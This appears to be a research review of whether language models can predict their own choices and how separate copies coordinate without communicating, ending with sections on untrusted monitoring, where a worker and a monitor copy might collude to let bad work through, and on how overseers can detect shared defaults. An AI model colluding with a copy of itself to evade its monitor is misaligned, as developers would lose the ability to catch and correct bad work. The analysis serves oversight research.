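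A version with random numbers would also need a different standard of comparison. Two ordinary answers from GPT-4o to a request for a number from 1 to 100 already differ about 39% of the time. Avoiding an earlier answer is also much easier than naming it, because GPT-4o almost never gives most of the hundred numbers and could avoid its earlier answer almost every time by choosing one of those.

### Does a model know more about itself than others do?

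Privileged access is information a model has about itself that an outsider lacks even after seeing the model's behavioural record. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares it to hunger, which a person can notice without observing their own behaviour. Researchers test for it by comparing a model's forecasts of its own behaviour with those of another forecaster, but they disagree about which forecaster to use.

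In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked a model questions about how it would respond to a given prompt, such as what the second character of its response would be. Asking about one feature of the response kept the model from simply answering the prompt. The model had to reply without any written reasoning, and the researchers checked its prediction against its actual response at temperature 0. For comparison, they also used other models trained on the same behaviour.

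Before training, the models' predictions of their own behaviour were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

Each model was also trained on another model's behaviour, with as much data as it had for its own. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama with 31.8% accuracy. Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6% accuracy, well below GPT-4o's 49.4% for itself. With more training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%, still below Llama's accuracy on itself.

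The calibration result is the most relevant to random choices, because it concerns how often a model gives each answer. If a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the second letter is "a" in 70% of its answers, so a calibrated forecast would give "a" a probability of 70%. The actual percentages came from sampling each prompt 20 times at temperature 1. After Llama was trained on its own behaviour, its average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7. When another model was trained on Llama's behaviour instead, the error fell only to 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answers, so Llama could not have copied the percentages from them.

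Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works through its own response internally, then uses it to predict the feature it was asked about. This would explain why the trained models failed to predict features of long responses, such as the main character's name in a story, since a model cannot work through a whole story internally before it starts writing its prediction. The models' advantage in predicting themselves also disappeared for some short answers. GPT-4o predicted whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from the user with 76.5% accuracy, slightly better than Llama's own 74.5%.

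#### The problem of similar models

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, objected that GPT-4o and Llama are very different models. A model resembles itself more than any other model, so its answers may fit its own behaviour best even if it has no privileged access to that behaviour. The right comparison is with a very similar model, such as one with the same design and training data but different random starting values.

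"Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language" tested 21 open models on grammar and next-word prediction. For each item, it measured a model's preference between two options from the model's probabilities, then asked the model which option was better. If models had privileged access to their own preferences, their answers should have matched their own probabilities better than those of a very similar model. The more alike two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, but there was no further improvement when the answers and probabilities came from the same model. On the grammar questions, the correlation between answers and probabilities never rose above 0.25, even within a single model.

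Some of the items were strings of randomly chosen words, which have no correct continuation. These items are closer to random choices than the grammar questions are, because a model cannot match its own preference just by knowing the right answer. The models showed no self-advantage on these items either.

This result doesn't directly contradict Binder and colleagues, because Song, Mahowald and Hu did not train any models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models were also poor at this before training. But the result leaves open how much of the trained models' advantage would have remained against a nearly identical model.

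Temperature is a clearer case. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. They counted a correct judgement as a modest form of introspection, because the temperature had affected the sentence, which had in turn affected the judgement. But the temperature setting acts after the network's calculation, so the network can infer it only from the resulting text, which an outsider can also read.

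A model needs to know its own temperature to forecast the percentages of its choices. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) tested whether four GPT and Gemini models could report theirs in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. They were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were at judging it, and no better than chance.

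#### Newer evidence for and against

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report privileged access in newer models without any training on self-prediction. Their benchmark has four tasks, and the models have to answer without written reasoning:

- *Predicting a word.* The model forecasts one of the first ten words of its response. Scores ranged from 38% to 60%.
- *Predicting a decision.* The model forecasts what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. Scores ranged from 54% to 70%.
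- *Identifying the question.* The model sees one of its responses and picks the question behind it from five similar wordings. Scores ranged from 36% to 61%, where guessing would give 20%.
- *Giving clues.* The model writes clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy guesses the word. Every model scored above 90%.

The clue scores are weak evidence of self-knowledge, because good clues work for almost anyone. The word scores are hard to judge without knowing the highest possible accuracy. If a model's most common fourth word appears in only 70% of runs, no forecast of that word can be right more than 70% of the time.

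The main evidence is that, on average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The text refers to the average of all the other models, but a figure caption refers to the average of the best-scoring ones, which would be a harder test. The comparison also does not adjust for how similar the models are, so Song, Mahowald and Hu's objection applies here too.

Naphade and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to forecast its decisions in the dilemmas. Its forecasts were much closer to the decisions it reached after reasoning than its immediate answers were. This could be self-knowledge, but asking for a forecast may also have led to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. In a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, the researchers found that asking for a forecast spread the model's attention more widely over the text. They interpret this as a broader analysis of the dilemma,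 which would improve a forecast even without self-knowledge.

In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Blandfort and Pawar reached the opposite conclusion. They measured how often models did certain things in nine sets of tests and asked the models to forecast those rates. One set, for example, measured how often a model gives in when a user challenges its correct answer, with a separate rate for each school or university subject. The models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table gives the average correlation between forecasts and measured rates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

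| Information provided | Source of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's record in other situations | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's record in other situations | Claude Sonnet 4, as an outside analyst | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
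| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, each about itself, averaged | 0.35 |
| None | Other models' measured rates, averaged | 0.53 |

More information improved the forecasts. Asking the model about itself gave forecasts that were no more accurate than asking about AI agents in general, and that predicted less harmful behaviour. The frontier models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than those of smaller models.

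The 0.35 for other models is slightly misleading, because averaging several forecasts cancels out some of their individual errors. It is fairer to compare each model's forecasts separately with its own behaviour and with that of the other models. The correlations were 0.27 and 0.25 respectively, so models had an advantage of only 0.02 in predicting themselves.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest how this fits with Binder and colleagues' results. A network has to compute its answer to a single prompt, so training could teach it to use the same calculation to forecast that answer. No single calculation contains a rate across hundreds of different conversations, so the network has no similar calculation to reuse when forecasting one. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on the models' own measured rates, the models got better at forecasting those rates, but the training also changed their behaviour,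 so some forecasts described how they had behaved before training.

#### What a positive result must rule out

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for calling a result introspection. The task must not be solvable from the input alone, and the model must form a representation of its own internal state, not just use that state. They re-examined experiments in which models had learned to predict labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well as the models. When Singh and colleagues replaced the labels with ones unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

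By these standards, Binder and colleagues' result meets the first condition but not the second, since a model could succeed by simulating its own response internally without representing anything about itself. The second condition hardly matters for forecasting a random choice, because a model that could reliably work out its own probabilities would forecast well even if this didn't count as introspection.

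In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted patterns associated with particular concepts into the internal activity of Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In another test, Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude normally called the word an accident, but accepted it as its own if Lindsey had also inserted the pattern for that word beforehand.

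The bread test suggests that a model can sometimes consult its earlier internal activity when judging an output, which a reader of the text cannot do. Singh and colleagues question how specific this ability is. They found that four open models often reported an inserted pattern when only the prompt was unusual, but they could not repeat the experiment on the Claude models. Recognising an output afterwards is also different from predicting one in a conversation that has not happened.

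### How little of this tests random choices

Most of these experiments concern quiz answers, grammar, ordinary text or behaviour under pressure. None tests whether a model can predict which random number it will give most often, or how often it will give that number.

The closest evidence on whether models can predict their own choices comes from comparing Huang and colleagues' secret-number test with the numbers GPT-4o gives when asked outright. In Jang and colleagues' tally, GPT-4o gave 7 in 97% of calls when asked for a number from 1 to 10, so a model that could predict its own choices should nearly always say yes when asked if its secret number is 7. One version of GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 60.5% of conversations, and two other versions never said yes to any number. The comparison is rough, because the prompts differed and Jang and colleagues may have used another version. The models' tendency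 to answer "no" may also have hidden some ability to predict their usual choice. Still, their answers about the secret number clearly did not match the number they would have chosen.

Blandfort and Pawar's distinction suggests that self-prediction is most likely to work when a model answers without reasoning. The probability that it answers 42 then comes directly from the network's calculations for that one prompt, and training helped in this kind of case in Binder and colleagues' experiments. When a model reasons first, the probability of each final answer depends on all the lines of reasoning it might write, which no single calculation contains.

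A direct test would be inexpensive. Researchers could ask a model for a number from 1 to 100 in several hundred fresh conversations and, in others, ask it for its favourite and its percentages. They would need to ask a closely related model the same question, and to allow for the possibility that the first model's training text described its favourites. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be a good subject because a perfect score is possible and its favourite, 47, is unusual enough that a forecaster using general knowledge of language models would probably name a different number.

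## How well separate copies agree without communicating

Two copies of a model can give the same answer even if the model can't accurately predict how often it gives each answer. Copies of GPT-4o often match without being told to, because the model favours one number. Copies that are told to match might do better.

### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) studied this kind of problem in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He asked people to imagine that they had to meet someone in New York City, with no agreed place or time and no way to communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Answers that stand out in this way are called focal points, or Schelling points.

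Which option stands out depends on who is choosing. In a 2005 interview with Region Focus, a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Schelling explained that many of his respondents were students in 1950s New England, where most men went to men's colleges and most women to women's colleges, so couples needed somewhere to meet. People also coordinate more easily on an option that is the only one of its kind. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads all picked different ones.

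Standard game theory cannot explain these results. Suppose two players win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. Every matching pair is an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching alone, and all hundred pairs win the same prize. The theory describes a game by its payoffs, which don't change if the labels 1 and 57 are swapped, so it gives no reason to prefer either number. Players who ignored the labels could only choose at random and would match 1% of the time. In a passage that Kets, Kager and Sandroni quote, Schelling concluded that how well people do at such games "cannot be discovered by reasoning a priori", which means researchers have to run experiments to find out.

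### Two ways to agree

Two players can agree because they have the same default answer, which each would give even without knowing that the other exists. They can also agree strategically, when each chooses an option because the other is likely to expect it.

The choices people make by default can be very different from the ones they make strategically. When Schelling asked people to write the same positive number as everyone else, two fifths wrote 1. People avoid such obvious numbers when choosing at random, but obvious numbers help when people are trying to match each other.

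Economists disagree about how people make the strategic choice. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) compared two theories. In cognitive hierarchy theory, players reason from shared beliefs about which option people lean towards before thinking about it. In team reasoning, each player asks what they should do as a pair. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. *Focal points revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) still described the question as unsettled.

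Bardsley and colleagues' experiments also provide a way to separate defaults from strategic choices. They used the same kinds of options with three instructions:

- *Pick:* choose an option.
- *Guess:* guess which option another participant would choose.
- *Coordinate:* choose the same option as another participant.

If players agree only because they share a default, they should agree about equally often under all three instructions. If they are thinking about each other, they should agree more often when told to guess or coordinate. The test can miss strategic thinking when the default is also the best strategic choice, because the answers then stay the same.

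### Measuring agreement

The coordination index is the probability that two players chosen at random from a group gave the same answer. If n players answered and m_j of them chose option *j*, then

coordination index = Σ m_j (m_j − 1) / (n (n − 1))

In one of Schelling's questions, pairs won a prize if both named the same side of a coin. Heads got 36 votes and tails got 6, so the index is (36 × 35 + 6 × 5) / (42 × 41), or 75%. This estimates the match probability, Σ p_i². The second number in each product is reduced by 1 so that no player is matched with themselves.

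Multiplying the index by the number of options gives the normalised index, which is 1.5 in this example. It averages 1 when everyone chooses at random. When everyone agrees, it equals the number of options, so the maximum is 2 for a coin and 5 for a question with five answers.

### Agreement without being asked

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave language models the questions from Bardsley and colleagues' experiments. Fourteen questions came from Amsterdam and 14 from Nottingham, and around 50 people had answered each one. In one, participants chose among Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, with every option worth 10 points.

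According to the "pick" prompt, the model's earnings depended only on its own decision. According to the "guess" and "coordinate" prompts, its partner was another language model. No prompt included an instruction to choose randomly. Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 for each of three orders of the options.

The table gives the average normalised index for people and for two families of models with 70 to 72 billion parameters. The Llama column pools three models and the Qwen column pools two.

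| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models agreed more often than people did, and their lead was largest when neither group was asked to coordinate. When told to "pick", people agreed little more often than expected by chance, while the models agreed often. The instruction to "coordinate" greatly increased agreement among people but added little for the models.

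Random choice scores 1, so the amount above 1 measures agreement beyond chance. On the Nottingham questions, Llama scored 1.50 above chance under "coordinate" and 1.21 above chance under "pick", or 81% as much. This ratio was between 81% and 87% across both model families and both cities, compared with 14% in Amsterdam and 17% in Nottingham for people. Most of the models' agreement could therefore come from shared defaults, while most of people's agreement depended on trying to agree. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026), a test in which one isolated copy gives clues to another, also concludes that successful coordination probably reflects tendencies the copies share from training.

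This comparison should be treated with caution because fifty people have different tastes, while a model has the same tastes in every run. It is therefore unsurprising that people agreed less when they could choose whatever they liked. A closer human equivalent would be one person answering the same question many times with no memory of the earlier answers.

The small number of orders may also have raised the models' scores. If a model always named the first option on the list, and each of the three orders started with a different option, two answers drawn from the pooled 90 would match about a third of the time. With five options, that gives a normalised index of about 1.6. Some of the models' agreement may therefore have come from choosing by position.

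Aharon and colleagues' main analysis pooled seven models (the five in the table plus OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 120B), and people clearly did better than this group on the Nottingham questions under "guess" and "coordinate". Agreement rose substantially when the researchers compared only models from the same family, whose answers were less varied. They write that people still did better on the Nottingham questions, but Llama did better under both instructions in their own figures, shown in the table. Copies of one model would probably agree even more often than different models from the same family.

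### Where people and models disagree

The largest gaps came from questions where one option stood out to people but not to models. When told to guess or coordinate, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night from the list of times, while the models split between two answers. In another question, the options were to win champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People trying to coordinate scored 4.33 out of 5, mostly by choosing money. The models scored 2.71, most often choosing chocolate. They scored 2.8 without being asked to coordinate, so the instruction did not help.

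Models sometimes chose an option for a reason few people would think of. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people told to guess mostly chose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. The only prime could work as a focal point if every player noticed it and expected the others to notice it too, but a list usually has several unique features, and the players have to settle on the same one.

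Aharon and colleagues ran the two GPT-OSS models with low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more reasoning did not clearly improve agreement and sometimes reduced it. GPT-OSS 120B often wrote a long analysis and then chose the first option. A common justification in the models' outputs was that another language model would probably do the same.

Aharon and colleagues describe the first-option rule as largely uninformative, which is true only because they shuffled the options. Two copies that saw the list in the same order would match every time if both followed the rule. The prompts did not mention that the order might differ, so the rule was a reasonable strategy.

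#### Telling models where people come from

Aharon and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt. The first was a recommendation to choose an option very different from the others. The second was a list of four features that can make an option stand out: having a property that no other option has, lacking a property that all the others have, being in the centre, and being the largest or smallest. In the third, the "culture" prompt, they told the model that it was in or from Nottingham or Amsterdam and that its partner, if it had one, was a person from the same city.

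Only the culture prompt improved agreement much overall. It raised the scores for the question about times to between 4.67 and 4.78 out of 5, and the models chose Saturday night nearly every time. But it didn't help with a question about Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, where people who were guessing or coordinating mostly chose Florida. The prompt recommending a very different option worked better there. It led the models to choose Ontario, the only option outside the United States, so they agreed with each other but not with people.

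The list of features made coordination worse in Nottingham. Scores under "coordinate" fell from 2.50 to 2.05 for Llama and from 2.14 to 1.77 for Qwen. The list covers what can make an option stand out, but it evidently doesn't identify which feature a model's partner will use.

The culture prompt seems to have worked mainly by changing what the models choose by default. For Nottingham, it raised Qwen's score by 0.48 under "pick" but by only 0.17 under "coordinate", and Llama's by 0.27 and 0.16. Telling the models to choose as a person from Nottingham gives them all the same character to imitate, which can make their answers more similar even when they aren't asked to coordinate.

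High reasoning effort could also backfire. GPT-OSS 120B often chose 1978 from the list of years because Nottingham Forest, a local football club, won the English league that year, and it chose red from a list of colours because the club plays in red. Both choices have a plausible link to Nottingham, but people guessing what someone else would say were more likely to choose 2000 as the year.

Models that agree with each other therefore may not agree with people. Aharon and colleagues measured this by mixing human answers with answers from GPT-OSS 120B. On the Nottingham questions under "coordinate", the mixed group's normalised index was 0.87 lower than that of people alone. The culture prompt reduced this gap to 0.49, and in Amsterdam it reduced the gap from 0.54 to 0.09.

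#### Dividing discs with a human partner

The models did better with people in a bargaining game, where the positions of the objects suggested an obvious rule. Two players each have a square on a nine-by-nine board scattered with discs of different values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value. Otherwise, both lose 20% of its value.

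In one of the games, five discs are worth 3, 3, 3, 1 and 2. If both players assign each disc to whoever is closer, one gets two discs worth 3 each and the other gets the remaining three, so both earn 6 points. If both claim everything, they disagree about all five discs and each loses 20% of 12, or 2.4 points. Any of the 2⁵, or 32, possible divisions is an equilibrium if both players choose it.

Aharon and colleagues paired the models' choices with those that 93 students had made in an earlier study. Two human players earned a combined 51 points across the games, and a human paired with GPT-OSS earned about 61. Always assigning discs to the closer player earned between 66 and 76, while claiming every disc against a human earned between 26 and 30.

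The larger GPT-OSS model was a much better partner. With the plain prompt, the human side averaged 18.8 points with the 20-billion-parameter model and 32.0 with the 120-billion-parameter model, while the model's own score stayed at about 28.5. Higher reasoning effort again made no clear difference. The game has no equivalent of the "pick" instruction, so it can't show whether the model was predicting its partner or would have divided the discs by distance anyway.

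### Five models and 75 prompts

*Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, has the same problem. It gave 75 short prompts, such as "An island", to five reasoning models from different companies. The models were told that they were playing with other AI models and would earn one point for each one that gave exactly the same answer, so the maximum score was 4 per prompt.

GPT-5 averaged 1.84, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each averaged 1.71, DeepSeek-R1 1.69 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.64. These scores mean that, on average, two models agreed on about 43% of the prompts. The author had expected them to agree more often, since they probably learned from much of the same text.

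All five answered 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10, and all five answered "pond" when asked for a minor lake. Four answered "Springfield" for a minor American town. Other prompts produced little agreement. When asked for an AI model, Grok named itself, and the answers to "A rich man" included "A poor man", "nothing" and the title of a song.

A commenter argued that the results showed "shared bias, not mutual reasoning", and that the experiment could not distinguish between them. The author replied that the models clearly understood the game, and quoted reasoning text in which Claude looked for a "Schelling point answer", although the prompt had not used that term. But the author agreed that running the same prompts without mentioning scores or matching would be useful.

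The reasoning text shows that Claude was trying to coordinate, but not that trying increased its score. The test did not include the "pick" instruction for comparison, and Aharon and colleagues' results suggest that this instruction could make a large difference. The answer 7 is particularly weak evidence of strategic thinking, because models also favour it when asked for a random number. "Pond" is more interesting because it is not the most natural answer to a request for a minor lake, but without a baseline nobody knows how often the models would have given it anyway.

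### When copies have to differ

When a game rewards players for choosing differently, a shared default is a disadvantage. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) included several such games in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, a test of 13 models. Each model played once against a copy of itself and was told that the other player was the same model. The researchers rotated the option labels so that a preference for the first option would not look like coordination.

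They scored each result by the copies' combined payoff, on a scale from −1 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best possible). A score of 0 means that the copies did as well as in the equilibrium with the lowest combined payoff, among the equilibria that treat both players alike.

Most of the open-weight models, which had at most 14 billion parameters, scored above zero in games that rewarded matching. In the game that rewarded different choices, several scored below −0.5, including Gemma 3 12B. These models had been told that the other player was the same model, but they evidently did not allow for it probably making the same choice.

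The two newer commercial models did much better. Gemini 3.5 Flash got the best possible result in five of the seven main kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the game that rewarded different choices, which a shared default cannot explain.

Two copies with identical prompts choose option A with the same probability *p*, so with two options they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. To differ more often, they need something that distinguishes them. Sinishaw and colleagues ran the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, so each copy could have followed a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option". This would be real strategic coordination, since the rule works only if the other copy follows it too. However, Sinishaw and colleagues write in their discussion that the copies had no player number to break the tie, which leaves the high scores unexplained.

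The open-weight models also did poorly in larger groups. In games for four to six copies divided into two teams, most scored below zero when each copy had three options. When it had to coordinate, Gemma 4 e4B, one of the two best models in these games, scored 0.13 with two options but −0.12 with three. The researchers did not test the commercial models in teams because of the cost.

### Conventions that form through repeated play

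Copies that interact repeatedly can agree much more often, because they can learn from earlier rounds. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, created groups of 24 copies of the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen copies each named a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy's prompt included its last five interactions, but not the fact that the copy belonged to a group.

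At first, the copies rarely chose the same letter. For three of the four models tested, whole groups settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds, while the fourth, Llama 2 70B, took longer. Groups of up to 200 copies also reached agreement.

Agreement doesn't require sophisticated reasoning about other players. In a two-letter version, copies of Llama 3.1 70B that matched in their first interaction used the same letter again 99.4% of the time, and those that failed to match switched letters 97.3% of the time. A letter that happens to become slightly more common produces more matches, so more copies keep it and it becomes more common still.

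The letter a group settles on isn't always random. When copies could choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, which individual copies strongly preferred from the start. But groups could also favour one letter when individual copies did not. Given Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 70B initially chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third interaction, M's share had risen to 56.3%, and groups eventually settled on M far more often than on Q.

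The bias came from how the model responded to its memory. When a copy had played M while its partner played Q, then switched to Q while its partner played M, it chose M next 85% of the time. With the two letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing a copy with an empty memory cannot detect this difference.

In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied how the outcome depends on group size. They used pairs of words and a memory of five interactions, which gives only 1,365 possible memory states. For each state, they read the probability of each word from the model's logits. They could then simulate thousands of copies without running the model again for every choice.

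Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o had to settle on either "White" or "African", groups of three chose "African" in 59.9% of the runs that reached agreement. The figure rose to 72.0% for groups of ten, 98.1% for groups of 100 and 100% (to three significant figures) for groups of 1,000. A few chance matches early on can decide the result in a small group, but they largely cancel out in a large one, so even a slight tendency in how the model responds to its memory can determine the winner.

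The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two copies to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few large groups never settled on either word. Some groups settled on the word that their members had initially chosen less often. For example, Llama copies initially chose "straight" more often than "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

The match rate in a single round therefore poorly predicts what happens over many rounds. Two copies that choose evenly between two words will match only half the time when they first meet, yet a large group of them may always end up using the same word. A copy's initial preferences don't reliably predict which word the group will settle on, either. For "her" and "his", copies of all four models that Flint and colleagues tested started with nearly identical preferences, but groups of Qwen and Phi copies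 settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama copies settled on "his".

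## What this means when one copy of a model checks another

The copies in these games played for points, but developers also pair copies of a model so that one does the work and the other checks it. The checker may grade answers, score behaviour during training, or read through what a coding agent did and flag anything suspicious. People could do this, but they are slow and expensive. Better models' mistakes are also harder for people to find, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. The most capable checker available is often the newest model, which may be the same one that did the work.

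Researchers call a model that checks another model an untrusted monitor if nobody has shown that it is safe, so it might act against its developers' intentions. The worry is that the monitor will collude with another copy of itself by deliberately letting that copy's bad work through. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that it had used Claude models to grade and monitor Claude Opus 4.6 "in ways that could create the potential for collusion".

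### What collusion would require

Suppose the two copies cannot communicate. To collude, they would have to meet three conditions:

1. *A shared goal.* Both copies want the same outcome, and their developers don't want it.
2. *Recognition.* Each copy realises that it is in a situation where the other could help, and that the other might be willing to.
3. *Matching.* Both settle on the same choice without having agreed on it beforehand.

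Collusion requires all three conditions at once, so it can't be more likely than the least likely of them. If there were a 2% chance that a model had such a goal, the chance of collusion would be at most 2%, even if its copies matched every time.

Using the same model on both sides matters most for whether the two share a goal. Unrelated models would each have to acquire the goal separately, but copies have the same weights, so if training gave it to one, the other probably has it too. This isn't certain, because the copies read different prompts and a goal may affect a model's behaviour only in some contexts.

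The coordination experiments test only whether copies can match. In the games where copies were told to coordinate, the researchers supplied the other two conditions in the prompt, which gave both players a reason to match, usually points, and described the game and the partner. A high score therefore shows that copies can match when given a common aim and told about each other. It isn't evidence that they would want to deceive a developer or notice an opportunity to.

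Even for matching, the scores don't transfer directly to a worker and its monitor, which have different instructions and read different material. Most of the experiments gave both copies essentially the same prompt. Different prompts can make matches much less likely, as Żatuchin's lottery tickets show. When the prompt mentioned a lottery, Grok 4.5's top ticket made up 72% of its answers, so two copies given such prompts would match at least 52% of the time. When the prompt was a plain request for numbers, no ticket made up more than 8% of the answers, so if one copy got that request instead, the two would match at most 8% of the time.

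On the other hand, models' weak self-prediction offers little protection, since copies with a shared default can match without it.

### The overseer can run the model too

The main counterargument is that two copies that have never communicated share only the model, and the overseer, meaning whoever is responsible for the checking, usually has the model too. The copies therefore lack the kind of private shared memory that two people could use to coordinate. If both copies favour an option, the overseer can find it by asking the model the same question many times. The Hangman proof relies on a similar fact, that anyone who runs the same conversation can find a secret that exists only as a model's tendency.

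The arithmetic favours the overseer. Because the match probability never exceeds the share of the most common answer, copies that match with probability *m* must have at least one option that comes up with probability *m* or more. An overseer who samples the same request *n* times will miss that option with probability at most

(1 − m)^n

An overseer needs fewer samples to find the copies' favourite answer when the copies match more often. When GPT-4o picks a number from 1 to 100, the match rate *m* is about 61%, and five samples leave less than a 1% chance of missing the favourite. At a match rate of 10%, the overseer needs 44 samples for the same assurance.

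This calculation assumes the overseer can send the same request. A model's choice depends on all the text in its context, which in real work may include long documents, program output and the model's own reasoning. In Ashery and colleagues' letter game, for example, Llama's preference for M became strong only after a particular history, so an overseer who sampled copies with an empty history would have missed it.

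A developer that keeps complete records can rerun a past context exactly. An outside auditor often can't, because companies may not release the reasoning text or the settings. Nobody can rerun a future context, so the overseer has to guess which situations will come up.

Matching is also harder for the copies because their choices depend on context. The worker doesn't see the monitor's instructions, and the monitor may see only part of what the worker saw. Neither can run the other many times to learn what it will do. An overseer with both sets of records can work out more easily than either copy where their choices coincide.

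It is harder for the overseer to know which choice to examine than to check a known one. A long piece of work contains thousands of arbitrary choices, and the model will have a favourite for many of them. A favourite is not evidence of collusion, since models have them even when nothing is at stake. The formula gives the work needed to check one known choice, so an overseer who doesn't know which choice matters has to do much more.

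A model might also behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested, which weakens some of the already limited direct evidence on collusion. Anthropic judged collusion unlikely in February, partly because its staff had spent tens of hours reading transcripts and found few important cases that the model scorers had missed. The staff chose a substantial minority of these transcripts by methods that didn't depend on a model's scores, such as random sampling. Anthropic also ran a few small tests of whether a model would overlook another copy's bad behaviour, and saw nothing concerning.

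The transcript reading is better evidence than the small tests, because people did the reading and much of the material came from actual training, while another Claude model graded most of the tests. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about collusion but conceded that the test scenarios were "likely not particularly realistic". By August it had raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, which covers far more than collusion, from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

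### Shared errors

A monitor can also approve bad work unintentionally. It may make the same mistake as the worker or prefer answers like its own. Someone who sees only the verdict can't distinguish either failure from collusion.

Suppose a model gets 10% of its tasks wrong. If a checker misses 10% of those errors, 1% of all tasks end up wrong and approved. If it misses 60% of them because it has the same misconceptions as the model, 6% do. The checker's overall accuracy could be the same in both cases. The share of tasks that end up wrong and approved depends on how often the checker fails on the particular tasks the model got wrong.

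Goel and colleagues built a measure of this overlap for multiple-choice questions. They start with the probability that two models give the same answer, Σ p_i q_i, averaged over all the questions. Accurate models agree often just by being right, so the measure then corrects for the agreement expected from two models with the same accuracies but independent errors:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

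If two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly, their expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 for the correct answer plus 0.1 × 0.1 / 3 for the wrong ones, or about 81%. If they actually agree on 90% of the questions, their similarity is about 0.46, compared with 0 if their errors were independent.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They compared each model only with models from other developers, so the trend can't come from companies releasing several versions of one model. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which fits the evidence that post-training narrows models' choices. But the models they tested are now old, and the study didn't establish what causes the trend.

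*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, so a monitor from another company may be less independent than it appears.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right on about 98% of questions.

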